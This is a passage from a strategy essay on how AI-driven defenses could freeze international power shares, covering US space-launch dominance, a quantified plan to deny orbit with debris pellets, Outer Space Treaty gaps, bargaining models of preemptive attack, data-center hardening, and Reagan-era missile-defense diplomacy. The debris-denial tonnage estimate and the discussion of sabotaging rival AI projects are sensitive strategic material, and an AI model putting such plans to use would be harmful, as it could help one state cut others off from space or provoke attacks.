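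Defensible resources can make a temporary lead permanent. Forethought imagines that better technology gives the United States 90 percent of world output. Once it reached the limits of technology, other countries would catch up and its share would fall. But if it took 90 percent of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, which is no more than its share of the world economy at the time, it would keep them after its technical lead was gone.

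### Could the United States shut others out?

Today's lead is in launching rockets. In November 2026, Forethought's *ForeWord* published a discussion between Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, and Tom Davidson. They discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once Starship, its very large reusable rocket, is flying. They also ask whether the country could "pull up the ladder" and keep rivals out of space.

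That 99 percent would belong mostly to one company. In 2018, an investigator at the rival company Blue Origin warned its owner, Jeff Bezos, that a fully reusable Starship might give SpaceX a monopoly on launches, according to the Civitas Institute. But the investment firm a16z counts 14 organizations that each put more than one orbital rocket into space in 2025, including six Chinese and four American ones. China would still be able to launch, but its capacity would be limited.

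Parrack and Davidson list several ways a lead in space launches could reinforce itself. The leader can take scarce orbits, test designs more often and gain experience with robots in space. Once it can manufacture there, it no longer has to lift everything from Earth. Most of these advantages would not stop a rival from following. To do that, the leader would have to destroy rockets or satellites, perhaps with orbiting interceptors like those planned for Golden Dome.

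Rivals could respond by jamming signals, hacking satellites, firing lasers from the ground or attacking launch sites. The Hoover Institution reports that China is developing ground-based lasers able to damage satellite sensors. Millidge's reasoning implies that attackers have the advantage near Earth, because satellites mostly follow predictable orbits and light reaches the low ones in a small fraction of a second. A country could therefore dominate launches and still be unable to protect what it had put in orbit.

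Parrack expects the United States to build the means to dominate space but refrain from using them. China might not want to rely on that restraint. Like any state whose rival is about to become much stronger, it faces a commitment problem, because the rival can't credibly promise not to use its future power. The two governments are already competing over the Moon. In March 2026, according to the Belfer Center, NASA announced a $20 billion plan for a permanent lunar outpost, with the clear aim of returning to the Moon before China gets there.

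Debris is another way to shut rivals out. A country could send self-sufficient machines into space and then fill low Earth orbit with pellets so that nobody could follow. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) estimates the average number of damaging collisions per launch as

E = nσvT,

where n is the number of particles per cubic meter, σ is the area the rocket exposes, v is the speed of the particles relative to the rocket, and T is the time it spends among them. The chance of getting through is e to the power −E. At present E is about 0.0000005, or one fatal collision in two million launches, mainly because a rocket crosses the crowded region in about eight minutes.

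By Forethought's formula, about 59,000 tons of millimeter-sized pellets would raise E to 10, and only one unshielded rocket in 22,000 would get through. (Forethought gives about 6,000 tons, which seems to come from a mistake in converting kilograms to tons.) Launching 59,000 tons would take about 390 Starship flights at 150 tons each. All the payloads launched in 2024 weighed about 2,000 tons in total.

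The plan has serious problems even for a country that could afford it. The formula assumes that every particle is the ideal size and that any hit destroys the rocket. Neither is realistic, so Forethought expects the amount of debris needed to be perhaps 10 to 1,000 times larger, even for unshielded rockets. Shielding would raise it further, because thin layers can break up small particles before they reach anything important. The finest debris soon falls out of orbit, so the country would have to replace it. Hundreds of launches full of pellets would be hard to hide, and other countries could bomb the launch sites. A country strong enough to stop them might not need the debris. In a comment on *Could space debris block access to outer space?*, the analyst calls the plan "much less of a big deal" than it first seemed.

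### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits states from appropriating any part of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on celestial bodies, but not conventional weapons in orbit.

The treaty is less clear about private property. An opinion article in California Globe says the treaty leaves private ownership open, and reports the author Rainer Zitelmann's view that nobody will mine asteroids or settle Mars on a large scale without property rights. But the treaty requires states to authorize and supervise what their companies do in space, and the New Statesman notes that states license companies to launch satellites. Many lawyers therefore think a government would break the treaty by recognizing its own company's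 claim to an asteroid.

Taking material is easier to justify than claiming land. A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell what they extract from an asteroid, but not own the asteroid itself. That distinction would matter little to a company that mined the whole asteroid. The 1979 Moon Agreement is stricter, declaring the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

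The treaty also sets no limit on how many solar collectors a state or company may put around the Sun. The owner would keep its rights to the machines, and others could not use the sunlight they absorbed. An owner with enough collectors could therefore hold most of the Sun's energy without claiming any territory. No court has had to decide whether this would count as appropriation by use.

Governments could write clearer rules, but *Global Space Futures 2050* (2023) considers a new state-led agreement unlikely because relations with China and Russia have worsened. It does note that the Cold War powers agreed on the 1967 treaty. Any member can withdraw from that treaty on one year's notice, so a state that expected to gain from open claims could give notice while its machines were still multiplying.

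## Ways to make waiting safer

In the model, a challenger should attack when (p − s)L is larger than c, where p is its chance of success, s is the share it already holds, L is the prize's long-run value and c is the cost of trying. An approaching freeze raises L. Governments could lower L by giving up the new defenses, but they would also lose the peace those defenses bring. The other terms are easier to change, and small changes can be enough to prevent an attack. With p at 0.5, s at 0.4, L at 16.8 and c at 1, the challenger should attack because its expected gain, (p − s)L, is 1.68. If its share rises to 0.45, the gain falls to 0.84 and the attempt is no longer worth making. Cutting its chance of success to 0.45 instead has the same effect.

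### Making attacks likely to fail

The AGI Rideout strategy is a plan for surviving the race to AGI, not for winning or slowing it. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI ecosystem resilient enough to withstand attack, which would lower a rival's chance of stopping American progress by force. They also want the country to get better at countering the new weapons that AI gives its rivals, which would reduce what any state could gain by getting ahead.

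*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), by an anonymous reviewer, lists the measures. The government would harden, disperse and duplicate data centers, and protect the people who work on AI. It would also create a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures, and an intelligence center to watch for dangerous uses of AI abroad. Mueller's earlier chapter, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, adds decoys, active defenses and spare capacity in allied countries.

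Suppose an attacker has an 80 percent chance of destroying any one data center, and a project can continue if a single center survives. Spreading the work over ten centers cuts the chance of stopping the project from 80 percent to 11 percent, if the attacks succeed or fail independently. In the earlier example of a state losing the race to superintelligence, evening the race was worth about 5 times one period's yield. If sabotage meant losing one period's yield, it would be worthwhile at an 80 percent chance of success but not at 11 percent.

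But if all ten centers rely on the same power line or software, the attacker can attack that instead. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that market concentration is creating such single points of failure on a national scale. Mueller adds that resilience does little to deter an attack that costs almost nothing. In the example, a cyberattack costing a tenth of one period's yield is worth trying if its chance of success is above 2 percent.

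The Cold War model for these measures is the second-strike force. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that guaranteed retaliation prevented nuclear war. He would combine resilience with formal American and Chinese pledges not to attack each other's AI projects.

The comparison with missiles is imperfect because a missile that survives an attack can be used to retaliate, while a surviving data center only lets its owner keep working. If only the leader protects its data centers, its rival loses a way to catch up and gains no safety in return, much like South when North got its defenses first. The anonymous reviewer similarly warns that Beijing could interpret American hardening as preparation for a breakout. The strategy is safer if China protects its own projects too, and the United States should be able to tolerate that because, as Mueller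 points out, most of these measures add little offensive power.

The reviewer also objects that a side whose AI can improve itself could get so far ahead that surviving the transition would only postpone its rival's defeat. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, in many small steps, which would leave time to adapt. If he is wrong, resilient data centers won't help the side that is behind, and, as Fearon argues, its safety will depend on its nuclear forces.

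People are already proposing the attacks that resilience is meant to defeat. In *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Collins (2026) reported in September that a former Obama administration official had suggested such bombing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it, which would make attacks on AI more damaging.

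According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), companies could already use proven technology to build data centers that protect AI models from theft, even by a hostile state's best spies. These designs don't protect the buildings from missiles, however. Katzke and Futerman noted that a rival that can no longer keep up by stealing has more reason to use force.

### Agreeing on shares before the freeze

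The other way to shrink p − s is to give the challenger more. In the example, the holder would lose less by making this concession than by fighting a war.

As with moving a border, the challenger has to control its share before the freeze instead of relying on a promise. AI chips on its own soil would meet that condition. Mueller advises making rewards continuous and conditional on good behavior, which suits the years before a freeze. But the other side can withdraw such rewards, so they don't guarantee the challenger a share.

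The two sides must also roughly agree on the challenger's strength. If the challenger estimates its chance of victory at 0.55 instead of 0.5, a share of 0.45 leaves the expected gain at 1.68, and the challenger still attacks.

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that advanced AI could make the prize so large that fighting over it would be foolish. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he gives each of two great powers 95 points if both cooperate. If one dominates, it gets 100 and the other gets -100. If both pursue dominance, either could win. A country that gave up cooperation for an open contest would need more than a 97.5 percent chance of winning to come out ahead on average. No division of a fixed prize could bring both sides as close to the value of victory as cooperation does in this model.

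But with these numbers, if one side is sure to cooperate, the other still does slightly better by cheating (100) than by cooperating (95). Drexler's answer is verification. Suppose that inspectors who catch a cheater in time turn its bid into an even contest, worth 0 on average, and that a cheater they miss always wins. A 5 percent chance of getting caught is then enough to remove the temptation to cheat. Inspections must be much better to overcome the fear that the other side will cheat anyway. If inspectors would catch half of all cheating, a country should cooperate only if it is at least 53 percent sure the other side is honest. That threshold falls to 11 percent if they would catch nine-tenths.

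Drexler acknowledges that his numbers measure material welfare and may undervalue the satisfaction of defeating an enemy or regaining sacred land. If victory were worth 200 points instead of 100, a 65 percent chance of winning an open contest would justify giving up cooperation. His argument is therefore weakest in disputes over places such as Taiwan, where neither side mainly wants wealth.

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he also takes the unusual view that defense could come to dominate without technology that favors defenders, because two countries can agree to build far more defenses than attacking forces and check that both comply. In the earlier case, an attacker must spend 1.5 times as much as the defender, so a neighbor with $20 billion can take a province guarded by $10 billion of forces. If each country builds $100 billion of defenses and limits its attacking forces to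 $20 billion, neither can conquer the other, even though an attacker still needs to spend only 1.5 times as much as the defender.

Drexler attributes the lack of interest in this option to ignorance of it, institutional inertia and distrust. He doesn't expect governments to change course now, but he wants them to prepare plans for a late pivot, when the dangers of an arms race have become obvious. He also wants them to press reluctant rivals more by warning of those dangers than by threatening punishment. Waiting that long is risky because the leader may by then think it can win, and Drexler notes that such confidence could provoke a preemptive strike. It would be safer to agree on inspections early, while neither side knows who will be ahead.

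### Giving everyone the defenses together

In the earlier example, a freeze that protected both neighbors left South with 8.4 and no reason to attack North. Reagan wanted something similar for missile defense. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the November 1985 Geneva summit, he told Mikhail Gorbachev that whichever country developed a workable shield would share it. He also offered to open American laboratories so that Soviet scientists could see that the research was defensive.

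At Reykjavik the following October, Reagan went further and proposed a treaty that would commit the United States to sharing the benefits of missile defense while both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. This would have removed much of the danger of a half-built shield, because neither side would have had ballistic missiles left for a disarming first strike.

Gorbachev did not believe Reagan. He had already pointed out in Geneva that the United States did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from Reykjavik records him replying that Washington would not sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories. He said that sharing high technology would be "a second American Revolution" and would not happen. Reagan answered that he would give up the project himself if he thought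 others would not get the benefits.

Reagan may well have meant his offer to share missile defense technology with the Soviet Union, but he had little more than two years left in office, and the shield would have taken longer than that to build. A later president would have had to hand over the technology when the United States was already protected and had lost much of its reason to share. A country that receives a shield can also study how to defeat it, which gives the owner another reason to hold something back.

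Laboratory visits would have shown what researchers were doing, but not what the United States would deploy or share ten years later. Gorbachev said he would agree to open laboratories only after a ban on space weapons. A credible arrangement would have needed both countries to build their shields in small, matching stages, with inspectors confirming each stage before the next began. A country that broke the deal would then have gained at most one stage's lead. Each side would also have had to test its own shield to be sure that it worked and that the supplier could not switch it off. Matching stages would not necessarily have meant equal numbers of interceptors, since Kent's calculations showed that equal shields could favor one side's missile force.

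Inspecting missiles is comparatively easy. At Reykjavik, Reagan asked for data exchanges, observers to watch intermediate-range missiles being destroyed, and inspections of those that remained. Gorbachev replied that once they got down to specifics, the Soviets would want verification three times as much as the Americans. The two countries signed a treaty with on-site inspections in 1987.

However, even a small disagreement about inspections can limit a treaty. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963, during negotiations over a comprehensive nuclear test ban, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union would allow three. That summer they settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal.

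AI is harder to inspect than missiles. Vaynman and Volpe point out that its military and civilian versions are often identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to be visibly different from civilian AI, for example by using distinct hardware or watermarks. Governments could give companies a commercial reason to join if they paid more for compliant systems or shut noncompliant ones out of their markets. But a state could cheat by leaving its military AI unmarked, so the cartel would still need a way to find unmarked systems.

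Defensive software may be the easiest thing to share, because a country that receives a formally verified program can check the proof itself instead of trusting the sender.

### Choosing the order and the speed

The RAND studies found that shields were less dangerous when both sides' forces could survive an attack, which suggests protecting those forces first. In the earlier example, each country had 1,000 warheads and a first strike left the victim with 100. A shield that could stop 200 warheads would stop all of those, so a country had reason to strike first even if it barely suspected an attack. If better protection let 400 warheads survive, 200 would get through the attacker's shield. In the example, the first 100 warheads to land destroy half of what a country values and the next 100 destroy half of the rest, so a country that struck first would lose three-quarters of what it values.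 It would lose nearly everything if it were attacked, so it would have to think an attack about 75 percent likely before striking first.

Some ways to provide such protection are cheap. Fearon reports a suggestion by Andrew Lim that if AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. The politics are harder, because each government has to accept that its rival's weapons will become more difficult to destroy.

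Gorbachev wanted to reduce missiles before anyone built defenses against them. At Reykjavik he proposed that both countries promise not to leave the treaty limiting missile defenses for ten years, cut their strategic weapons by half and confine work on space defenses to laboratories. The State Department notes that Reagan found the proposals encouraging but disagreed with the restriction on testing. The summit ended without a deal, largely because of that restriction. A ten-year limit would have given both sides a known date to prepare for, so they would have needed to agree well before then on what came next.

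A cut-off date that has already passed, like the 1967 date in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, removes the reward for seizing a position at the last minute. It works where the position is valuable only if others recognize it. Governments could, for example, divide future rights to space resources by each country's population in some past year, so that nobody would gain a larger legal share by launching machines early. But a state that could hold what it took without others' recognition could ignore the rule.

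Kreps favors a quick transition to AGI and Brundage a slow one. For defenses in general, the better choice depends on whether they can be in place before an attack can be prepared. If every side can get its defenses within three months and an attack takes six months to organize, a quick transition protects everyone before anyone can attack. If the defenses take years, a gradual change is safer because the holder can compensate the challenger along the way. In the earlier case where the challenger held 0.3, the amount the holder could secure grew by 3.7 in a single period, while peace saved only 2.0. Spread over four periods, the same growth would come in steps of roughly 0.9, each of which could be within what peace saves.

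Governments could spend years on tests, inspections and agreeing on shares, then deploy the defenses everywhere at once. But one side could deploy its own early, creating the one-sided freeze the plan was meant to prevent.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in August 2026 by the Institute for Progress (IFP), recommends keeping international cooperation possible and deciding on the speed of AI development later. The government would first specify the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and give companies incentives to change course only if they passed it. But a threshold known in advance might encourage companies to do as much as possible just before reaching it.

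### Who deserves a share?

Guaranteed shares go to whoever could otherwise start a fight. In the model, a group with no share attacks only if its chance of taking the whole prize is above about 6 percent. A bargain designed only to keep the peace therefore gives nothing to a small country without an army, a persecuted minority or people not yet born. It may also reward a state for land it stole, or a dictator for holding on until the talks. Strong defenses could then make an unjust distribution permanent.

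This objection is serious because peace alone does not make a distribution fair. But a race would probably not help the people the objection is about, since they are the least able to win one. A better response than racing is to change the terms of the bargain.

An agreement could limit how long a challenger keeps what it seizes, for example by redividing the prize after ten periods regardless of who held it before. With that limit, the expected gain from an attempt falls from 1.68 to 0.77, below the cost of 1. Any limit of up to 14 periods keeps the gain below the cost, so in this example a time limit makes a seizure less attractive and also leaves room for a fairer division.

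A time limit is hard to enforce because, by the time it expires, the holders are protected by their defenses and someone has to make them give up their power. The limit is more credible if the holders depend on others for things like fuel, spare parts or access to markets. Even then, a temporary arrangement can easily become permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

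Rules for later revision are more flexible. A council could review shares at fixed intervals and change them by a large majority that included weaker states. Strong states might prefer to fight before the freeze if shares were too easy to change, but the council might never change anything if each strong state had a veto. The rules should cover conquered holdings as well as agreed ones, since otherwise states could escape revision through conquest.

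The negotiators could also reserve a share for people who now have no power. Suppose two equal powers each have an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose the equivalent of about 6 percent of the prize by fighting. Neither gains by attacking if it already has at least 44 percent of the prize, so together they need 88 percent. They could give the other 12 percent, which they save by avoiding war, to others without giving either power a reason to attack. They may prefer to keep it, and nothing in the model gives them a reason to share. If they do give it away, the recipients will need their own defenses before the freeze, because otherwise either power could take their share without losing much.
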